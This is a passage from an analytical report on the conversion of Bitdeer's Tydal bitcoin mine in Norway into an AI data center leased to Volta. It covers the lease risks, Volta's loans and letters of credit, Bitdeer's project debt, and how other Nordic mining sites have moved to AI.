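| Electricity prices rise | Volta | Passing the cost on to the lab |
| Bitdeer hands over a hall late | Bitdeer loses rent, and Volta loses income from the lab | Penalties or extensions, if the contracts include them |
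| The lab stops paying before year 6 | Volta, then its lenders | New customers for the GPUs; bank support for the rent |
| The lab leaves after year 6 | Volta | Renewal, new customers or bank support |
| Volta leaves after year 10 | Bitdeer | A new tenant |

If Volta failed, its lenders might keep paying rent to Bitdeer. The loan package covers the Norwegian lease as well as the 36,000 chips, according to 信報's *不再兜底 高盛摩通拒絕承銷一筆SI晶片貸款*. Lenders that took over the GPUs would earn nothing from them without power and cooling, so staying at Tydal might be cheaper than moving 500 racks. This incentive would last only while the chips were valuable, and by year 7, with the GPU loan repaid, those lenders would have no reason to step in.

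### Volta's shares and loans

Volta has announced or arranged three sources of money. The smallest is the $300 million share sale in August. If the $2.4 billion valuation includes the new money, the investors bought an eighth of the company.

The second is a $5 billion program with Azora, a Spanish asset manager. Volta announced it in August as "non-dilutive", meaning existing shareholders keep their full share of the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*, reported that the start-up had "lined up" the $5 billion, which does not establish that Volta had received it.

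The third is the loan package sold in October, also about $5 billion. When JPMorgan began approaching lenders in late August, Stanciuc noted that nobody had said whether the package was the Azora program under another name. The October loans are tied to one lease and one order of GPUs, while Ticong describes the Azora money as a program for AI infrastructure projects in general. The two are therefore probably separate, but no published account confirms this, and adding them to get $10 billion would be a mistake.

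JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs took less risk on the loans than banks usually do. They underwrote only the $1.3 billion that supports the lease, which means they promised the borrower that money even if too few investors wanted to buy the debt. For the $3.7 billion GPU loan, they promised only to try to find investors. 信報 reports that banks normally underwrite an entire package.

Investors bought the loans, but on terms worse for Volta than the banks had first offered. The banks initially proposed an interest margin of 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points over SOFR, the standard benchmark for dollar loans, and a price of 97 to 98 cents per dollar of debt. The final terms were 6.5 points and 95 cents. Volta therefore received about $4.76 billion and must repay $5.01 billion. The $250 million difference is nearly as much as it raised from its shareholders in August. 财联社 adds that Volta must pay a penalty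 if it repays early, which will make refinancing harder if interest rates fall.

The final yield was above 11%. Dimauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took the high rates and a provision about credit ratings as signs of "skittishness" among lenders. Neither loan had a rating when the banks offered it. For comparison, 李 puts the yield on CoreWeave's summer loan at about 10.44%.

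Volta's short history explains only part of its borrowing cost. Lenders had become more cautious about AI generally, and 财联社 reports that even Anthropic was paying 10% on the riskier part of a $60 billion loan package for its own chips. Volta's lenders also had to consider what 36,000 used GPUs would sell for if the lab stopped paying.

The completed sale removes one of the main doubts about Tydal. In late August, Volta had a lease and a customer but no announced loan for the computers. If the funds have been released as reported, Volta can pay for most or all of the racks. Before the discount, the GPU loan comes to about $103,000 per GPU, or $7.4 million per rack. Volta would have to cover any shortfall with money from the share sale or another lender.

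### How the letters of credit would work

In August Bitdeer expected affiliates of JPMorgan and "another top-tier global financial institution" to arrange about $1.3 billion in letters of credit. Goldman Sachs, which sold the loans alongside JPMorgan, is the obvious candidate for the unnamed institution.

According to 李, the $1.3 billion loan provides the cash collateral for these letters. Volta borrows the cash from investors and deposits it with the banks, which issue the letters. If Bitdeer makes a valid claim, the bank pays Bitdeer and recovers the money from the deposit. Bitdeer therefore relies on a large bank's credit, while the loan's investors bear most of the risk that Volta fails.

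财联社 instead says the $1.3 billion is to pay for the use of the data center. Li's description is more likely to be right, because it is more specific and the loan exactly matches the planned letters. If Volta got into trouble in its fourth year, a deposit would still be available, but money used for ordinary rent would be mostly gone.

If the deposit earns about the benchmark rate, this protection costs Volta a net 6.5-point margin, or $85 million a year, which is more than a third of the first year's rent. An established company with a strong credit rating could probably have signed the same lease without this protection.

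The $1.3 billion would cover a little more than the first five years of rent, or 49% of the ten-year minimum. It is slightly more than the $1.16 billion due in years 7 to 10, after the lab's contract ends. The parties may have chosen the amount to cover those years, though they have not explained it.

However, the loan behind the letters lasts six years, so Volta has to repay it around October 2032, shortly before the lab's contract would end. Volta could repay it from the deposit, but then the banks would have no security for their promise. To keep the letters in place for the years the loan doesn't cover, Volta would need a new loan or its own savings.

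Leases often let the landlord draw the full amount of a letter of credit if the tenant fails to replace it before it expires. Such a clause would leave Bitdeer well protected in years 7 to 10, but without it the support could end just as the lab became free to leave. Bitdeer has not published any such clause, the expiry dates or any schedule for reducing the amount.

Support limited to the early years would not be unusual. Nvidia guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the rent that Nscale, another computing company, owes a bitcoin miner for a site in Texas. The guarantee covers the first five years of a 10.5-year lease, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*.

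Neither Bitdeer nor the banks appear to have announced that the letters for Tydal have been issued. The October loan should have supplied the cash, and Bitdeer was still presenting the lease as a success in November, so the letters have probably been issued or are close to it. Until Bitdeer confirms this, the $1.3 billion remains a planned protection. Bitdeer can terminate the lease if Volta misses the milestones for this support, but that right is useful mainly as a threat, because terminating would leave Bitdeer with nearly finished halls and no tenant.

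### Bitdeer's loan for Tydal

Bitdeer also needs to borrow. In August it said it had engaged financial institutions to arrange project-level debt for Tydal, and that it expected the loan to pay for all the remaining work and provide "significant additional capital" for other projects. Lenders on a project-level loan rely mainly on the site and its rent rather than on the whole company. That suits Bitdeer, which had $1.9 billion of borrowings at the end of March and has been losing money.

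Bitdeer did not appear to have announced the loan by early December. Jones reports that it had $213.7 million in cash on 30 September, which would not have covered the remaining work. Because the first two halls are due on 31 December, Bitdeer must already have paid much of the cost or owe it to others. It has presumably used its general funds, other borrowing or credit from suppliers.

The Virginia bond gives an idea of the price. Affiliates of the investment firm Blue Owl sold $1.1 billion of five-year debt in September for a site with 76 MW of IT capacity. CoreWeave has leased all of it for 15 years for $2.94 billion. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds BB-, three steps below investment grade, and cited reliance on a single tenant with weak credit as a key risk. Tydal has the same risk, and its tenant is even younger, but the letters of credit would offset part of it.

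At the same 9.25%, repaying $500 million over ten years would cost Bitdeer about $79 million a year. It expects to keep about $209 million of the first year's rent, 2.6 times that amount. Lenders usually want a margin of safety, and if they required income of 1.5 times the payments, Bitdeer could borrow about $885 million over ten years. A cautious lender that counted only on the lab's six years would lend about $620 million, enough to finish the halls. Bitdeer's claim that the lease can support more debt than Tydal needs is therefore credible.

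The letters matter to these lenders as much as to Bitdeer. After six years of payments on a ten-year loan of $500 million, Bitdeer would still owe about $254 million. If Volta then stopped paying, letters worth $1.3 billion would cover that debt five times over. If the letters had already expired, repayment would depend on finding a new tenant.

A lender will probably offer Bitdeer better terms once Volta has accepted the first two halls, because much of the construction risk will be gone. Until then, Bitdeer has to find the money elsewhere while its mining business earns very little. If cash ran short, it could sell shares or postpone spending at other sites. Delaying the second pair of halls would be a poor way to save, since it would delay their rent.

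Borrowing the larger amount, $885 million, would also mean using Tydal's rent to help pay for projects elsewhere, which would receive almost half of the money. Debt payments would total $139 million a year, two-thirds of what Bitdeer expects to keep from the first year's rent.

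## What happened at other Nordic mining sites

Other owners of Nordic bitcoin mines began moving into AI before Bitdeer emptied Tydal, and most of them are still far from finished.

| Site | Owner | What it mined | AI customer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway | Nscale | Bitcoin | ByteDance | New AI building about a fifth in service |
| Blönduós, Iceland | Borealis | Bitcoin | Bit Digital | GPUs installed in 2024 |
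| Boden, Sweden | HIVE | Ether, then bitcoin | None named | Mining cut back, AI upgrades planned |
| Namsskogan, Norway | Bitzero | Bitcoin | OneQode, by letter only | Grid work under way |
| Kokemäki, Finland | Bitzero | No known mine | None | Being designed |
| Molde, Norway | Bitdeer | Bitcoin | None | Probably still mining |
| Hadsel, Norway | Kryptovault | Bitcoin | None | Closed in 2024 |

### Why miners came north

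Bitcoin miners came to northern Norway and northern Sweden mainly for cheap electricity from surplus hydropower and wind power. Cold air made it easy to cool rigs with fans, and both countries taxed data centers' electricity lightly until 2023. Demand for sites jumped in 2021, when China banned mining and owners there had to move their rigs abroad or sell them.

Cheap power no longer guarantees a profit. *Power, Not Processing, Drives AI Infrastructure Race* (Scott, 2026), a promotional article about Bitzero, reports that the company pays 3 to 4 US cents per kWh in Norway. It puts the company's cost of mining a bitcoin at about $50,000, but a coin sold for about $43,700 in early December. With rigs as efficient as those in the Tydal example, electricity at 3.5 cents per kWh would cost about $29,000 per coin, so the $50,000 figure must reflect older rigs or include other costs.

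Some Nordic sites mined ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, instead of bitcoin. Ether miners used GPUs, which, unlike bitcoin rigs, can do other work. Ethereum stopped paying miners in September 2022, 19 months before the latest bitcoin halving, so the owners of these sites had to find a new use for their halls. Most of their GPUs were too weak for large AI models, but their staff had experience running thousands of GPUs.

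### Glomfjord: a new building beside an old mine

Glomfjord, an industrial village on the coast of northern Norway, has gone further than the other Norwegian sites. Hydrokraft opened a data center there in 2021, and Arkon Energy acquired the business in September 2022, according to Data Center Map's *Nscale Glomfjord AI Data Centre*. Arkon provided infrastructure for cryptocurrency mining and later spun out Nscale as an AI company, according to an article quoted by Lockwood.

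Nscale had AI hardware working at Glomfjord by 2024. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists a system there with 66,528 processor cores. That number matches 66 servers with four AMD GPUs each, or 264 GPUs, which would draw only about 0.2 MW. Datacenter Forum reported that Nscale said the site was operating at 30 MW when it announced an expansion to 60 MW. Most of that 30 MW was presumably still going to mining or to GPUs not counted in the ranking.

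The expansion is a new 30 MW liquid-cooled building. Nscale is developing the site for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and was six months behind schedule in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Only 6.4 MW of the planned 30 MW was in service, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026), which relays a Data Center Dynamics report.

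A transformer fire in December 2025 destroyed switchgear at Glomfjord, and temporary generators kept the cooling running. The cooling system later leaked, and repairs took several weeks. The report's sources also blame slow construction and restrictions from local authorities for the delay, and neither the fire nor the leak seems to explain most of it. Nscale moored a floating hotel so that workers could live closer to the site. It reportedly paid no penalty for the delay because it had warned the customer in advance.

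Tydal's builders are attempting a much larger job in about the same time that Glomfjord has lost to delays and a few months more.

Nscale's accounts list contracts worth up to $103.4 billion at the end of August, but only $2.6 billion of that was for service already active. Its five operating data centers had a combined 55 MW, less than half the power Volta's halls at Tydal would need.

### Boden: tax trouble and a smaller conversion

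HIVE, a Canadian company, has operated in Boden in northern Sweden since 2018. It mined ether with GPUs there and switched to bitcoin rigs after Ethereum stopped paying miners.

In October 2025 HIVE announced that it would convert a basic data center in Boden into a liquid-cooled hall for 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, starting that quarter, according to w.media's *HIVE Digital upgrades AI Cloud infrastructure in Sweden* (2025). HIVE planned for the hall to meet Tier III, an industry standard that requires staff to be able to take any single piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without stopping the computers. The data center is probably the 7 MW site mentioned in The Block's *HIVE to phase down bitcoin mining in Sweden*. HIVE's chief executive, Aydin Kilic, told Datacenter Forum that reusing existing infrastructure brings in cash much sooner than building on undeveloped land. HIVE has not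 confirmed that the hall is finished.

HIVE's larger site, the 32 MW Big Boden, is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the municipal council approved its sale to HIVE, which had been a tenant there for eight years, according to w.media's *HIVE Digital Technologies to acquire Boden Data Center in Sweden* (2026). HIVE plans to upgrade it to Tier III for Nvidia systems, according to The Energy Mag's *HIVE Wins Approval to Buy 32 MW Sweden Data Center*. The company says it has invested $100 million in the region since 2018 and paid $60 million in taxes there. The $100 million covers eight years of mostly mining, so it doesn't measure the cost of converting the site.

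Swedish tax policy helped push HIVE out of mining. The company accuses the authorities of misusing tax rules and was considering ending its Swedish mining entirely, according to crypto.news. Much of Sweden's conflict with its miners has been over value-added tax (VAT). A business can normally reclaim the VAT on its equipment if it sells taxable services, but the tax agency argues that a company mining for itself has no customer and so sells nothing. A company that rents out GPUs has customers, so converting to AI can make the equipment cheaper as well as bring in more revenue.

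Moving from mining to AI doesn't end disputes over a company's past. Northern Data, a German company, acquired a data center in Boden in 2021, mined ether with GPUs and then moved into AI computing. In September 2025 investigators searched its offices in Germany and Sweden over suspected VAT fraud. Northern Data denied wrongdoing and said the authorities had misunderstood its business.

HIVE intends to sell the computing itself, so it needs many smaller customers instead of one tenant for the whole building. HIVE would depend less on a single company's credit, but it has to buy the GPUs and keep them rented.

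### Bitzero's letter for Namsskogan

Bitzero's site at Namsskogan, in northern Trøndelag, is the closest match to Tydal. In May 2026 OneQode, a cloud and network company, signed a binding letter to lease all 110 MW there for 15 years. Bitzero (2026) valued the deal at about $2.6 billion, excluding annual increases and electricity. On 15 June it stated that the parties had not signed a definitive lease and still had to settle the technical specifications and credit support, among other conditions.

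The rent for Bitzero's 110 MW is $131 per kilowatt a month before annual increases, in line with Tydal's. Tydal's rent starts at $160 per kilowatt of IT capacity, or about $146 per kilowatt of gross capacity. Bitzero doesn't say whether its 110 MW is IT or gross capacity, but gross is more likely because the company describes the project in terms of transformers and grid equipment.

By June, construction had begun on the foundations for two 60 MW transformers due for delivery in September, and the regional grid company was enlarging its substation. The two transformers could supply 110 MW together, but if one failed, the other could carry only about half the load. An AI tenant would want at least one more transformer or enough older equipment to supply the rest. OneQode aims to start the first computers in the first half of 2027 (OneQode, 2026).

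Money is the larger obstacle. Converting Namsskogan would cost roughly $410 million at Tydal's remaining cost of $4.1 million per megawatt of IT capacity. Bitzero reported total assets of $51.3 million and liabilities of $44.7 million as of 30 June, and its accounts include a note on whether it can continue as a going concern (Bitzero, 2026). It reports that it has since repaid a $25 million debt (Bitzero, 2026), and its shares were worth about $275 million at the start of September. Bitzero would almost certainly need a large loan, and lenders would want a signed lease and a bank guarantee first.

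The plan for the site has also changed recently. In an earlier release, Bitzero described the Namsskogan expansion as a mining project, with a potential of about 10 EH/s in one phase and about 30 EH/s in another.

Bitzero's Finnish project, Kokemäki, appears to be a new development rather than a conversion. Engineers have completed a study for up to 520 MW and identified a 400 kV connection point. The company hopes to have 80 MW ready in 2027, but in June it had no tenant and was only starting to design the buildings.

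### Iceland's mixed campuses

In Iceland, miners often rented space in data centers that also served other customers, so the operator could replace a departing miner without converting the whole site at once.

Borealis's campus at Blönduós, in northern Iceland, opened with bitcoin miners as its main customers. In early 2024 Bit Digital, an American bitcoin miner, began renting out 2,048 Nvidia H100 GPUs housed there, which would draw about 3 MW. This is a working AI business at a former mining campus, but it is far smaller than Tydal, and the GPUs may have gone into space that never held mining rigs.

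AtNorth made a similar change on a larger scale. Under its old name, Advania Data Centers, it rented much of its campus near Keflavík airport to miners, and it has since turned to AI and scientific computing.

### Molde, where Bitdeer probably still mines

On 31 October 2025, Bitdeer listed 84 MW of electrical capacity at Molde, all of it online, and the figure evidently hadn't changed by August 2026. A Bitdeer list of AI data centers under construction includes Tydal and sites in Washington State, Tennessee and Ohio, but not Molde. So Bitdeer is probably still mining at Molde, unless it has switched off the rigs because of December's hashprice.

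Data Center Map's *Bitdeer Molde* lists the site in Elnesvågen, a village north of the town of Molde. Baxtel lists a separate site about 13 km away under the name Troll Housing, the landlord that Bitdeer bought in 2024. Either the 84 MW is split between two places or one directory has the wrong location. A split would make Molde harder to lease to an AI company, which would want its GPUs close together.

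Bitdeer has not explained why it converted Tydal before Molde. The price of power can't be the reason, since both sites are in the same price area. Tydal had more than twice Molde's capacity and nearly new halls with water cooling. Molde's rigs were in containers when Bitdeer bought the site, so AI racks would need a proper building there.

The incentive to convert Molde is still strong. At December's hashprice, 84 MW of fairly modern rigs would earn about $9 million a year after electricity at 4 cents per kWh. At Tydal's starting rent and PUE, the same power would bring in about $147 million a year before the cost of rebuilding.

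### What happened when the Hadsel mine closed

Kryptovault's mine at Stokmarknes, in the northern Norwegian municipality of Hadsel, closed in September 2024 after years of complaints from neighbors about its fans. The mine had used about 80 million kWh a year, an average of 9 MW, which is roughly as much as 3,200 homes use.

The closure cost the local grid company, Noranett, about a fifth of its income. Norwegian media reported that a typical household would have to pay around 2,500 to 3,000 kroner more a year in grid charges. The lines and transformers cost nearly as much to run without the mine. Norwegian rules let a grid company recover its approved costs from its customers, so when a large customer leaves, the others cover its share.

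A successful conversion avoids this problem because the site keeps paying for the grid. Tydal is a much larger customer than Hadsel's mine was, but its grid company, Tensio, serves most of a county of nearly half a million people and could spread a loss across more customers. The data center is also paying for its own transformers at the Nea substation, so other customers would not have to pay for them.

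### What the sites with AI customers have in common

| Site | Power connection | Second grid feed | Fiber | Liquid or water cooling | Room to expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tydal | 180 MW, 100 MW guaranteed | Claimed | Several routes | Already in the newer mine | Two later halls |
| Glomfjord | 60 MW after expansion | Unknown | Two connections | In the new building | New 30 MW building |
| Namsskogan | 110 MW planned | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Larger substation |
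| Boden (HIVE) | 32 MW and 7 MW | Unknown | Unknown | Planned | Unknown |
| Molde | 84 MW | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Room to expand best distinguishes the sites that have attracted interest from AI companies from those that have not. Nscale won ByteDance's business with a new building at Glomfjord, and OneQode's letter depends on new transformers and a larger substation at Namsskogan. At Tydal, nearly four-fifths of the mine's capacity dated from 2025. No owner in the table has leased an old mining hall to a large AI tenant without modifying it.

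Connection size matters too, but it doesn't fully explain which sites have AI tenants. Molde has none, although its connection is larger than Glomfjord's will be after the expansion. A site doesn't need existing water cooling, since Nscale could include it in a new building. A lack of fiber probably didn't hold Boden back, because Meta has run a very large data center in nearby Luleå since 2013. The sites can't be compared on whether they have a second grid feed, since only Tydal advertises one.

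The owner's business may matter as much as the site. Nscale sells AI computing and could approach ByteDance directly, while Bitdeer needed Volta to bring a customer to Tydal. HIVE chose to sell its own computing, so the lack of a sole tenant in Boden doesn't mean the site failed to attract one.

Only Tydal and Glomfjord have a large outside customer under contract, and Namsskogan has a letter. With so few cases, one more lease, at Molde for instance, could change the pattern. Failed attempts are probably missing, because owners announce tenants but seldom announce that a tenant turned them down.

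### Will Tydal be Norway's largest AI data center?

Bitdeer expects Tydal to be Norway's "largest operational AI data center" on completion and one of the largest in Europe by installed capacity, Datacenter Forum reported in March. Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented Bitdeer in the lease, says only that it should be "among Norway's largest".

Tydal's main rival in size is Nscale's purpose-built campus at Kvandal, near Narvik, which has a planned capacity of 230 MW according to Blackridge Research. If Nscale builds all of it, the campus will exceed Tydal's 180 MW, and the claim that Tydal is the largest can hold only until then.

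Nscale is now building much less than 230 MW in Narvik. The contractor Hent has contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 MW and expects to finish them in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026). Epoch AI projects 92 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2026. The two figures probably describe the same project. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power matches 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the number Blackridge Research reports for Microsoft at Narvik. At Tydal's power per GPU, that many GPUs would need about 100 MW.

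Epoch AI's date looks too early. Its satellite images from 5 July show cooling equipment on all three buildings but no sign that any was operating. A photo caption in Valle (2026), *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, dates the first data center at Narvik to 2027.

If Epoch AI is right, Narvik will have more capacity than Tydal at the end of 2026, because Bitdeer plans to hand over only 60.5 MW of IT capacity at Tydal by then. Tydal would overtake Narvik in spring 2027 with 121 MW and reach about 164 MW after the last two halls open in the second half of that year. Bitdeer's claim is likely to be true for a time if it meets its dates. But even after the handovers, Tydal can't count as the largest operating AI data center until Volta has installed enough racks.

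Nscale raised $790 million for the Narvik project in the spring, shortly after signing an agreement with Microsoft for the campus, according to The Next Web (2026). Fenstad names OpenAI as the customer, but Microsoft is more likely because the other accounts name it. Images of the site show backup generators being installed beside the first building, but nobody has reported any at Tydal.

The later phases at Narvik are less certain. In November, Microsoft declined an option to more than double a data-center contract with Nscale, according to Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*. If the contract is for Narvik, the option could have covered the growth from 100 MW to 230 MW, and Nscale would need another customer for the added capacity. The energy regulator, NVE, also warned Nscale of a fine for starting construction at Narvik without the required waste-heat analysis,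 according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026).

Nscale has also applied for 140 MW at a second site in Narvik municipality and for 1,000 MW in Helgeland, but both projects are still in Statnett's queue. The American company Crusoe is the customer for the second building at Polar's Tørdal campus, but that building adds only 40 MW.

The claim also depends on what counts as an AI data center. Google has reserved about 240 MW of grid capacity for its site in Skien, more than Tydal's entire connection. Google can run AI there alongside search, video and its other services, so Tydal could be the largest site built for AI even if Skien is a larger site that also runs it.
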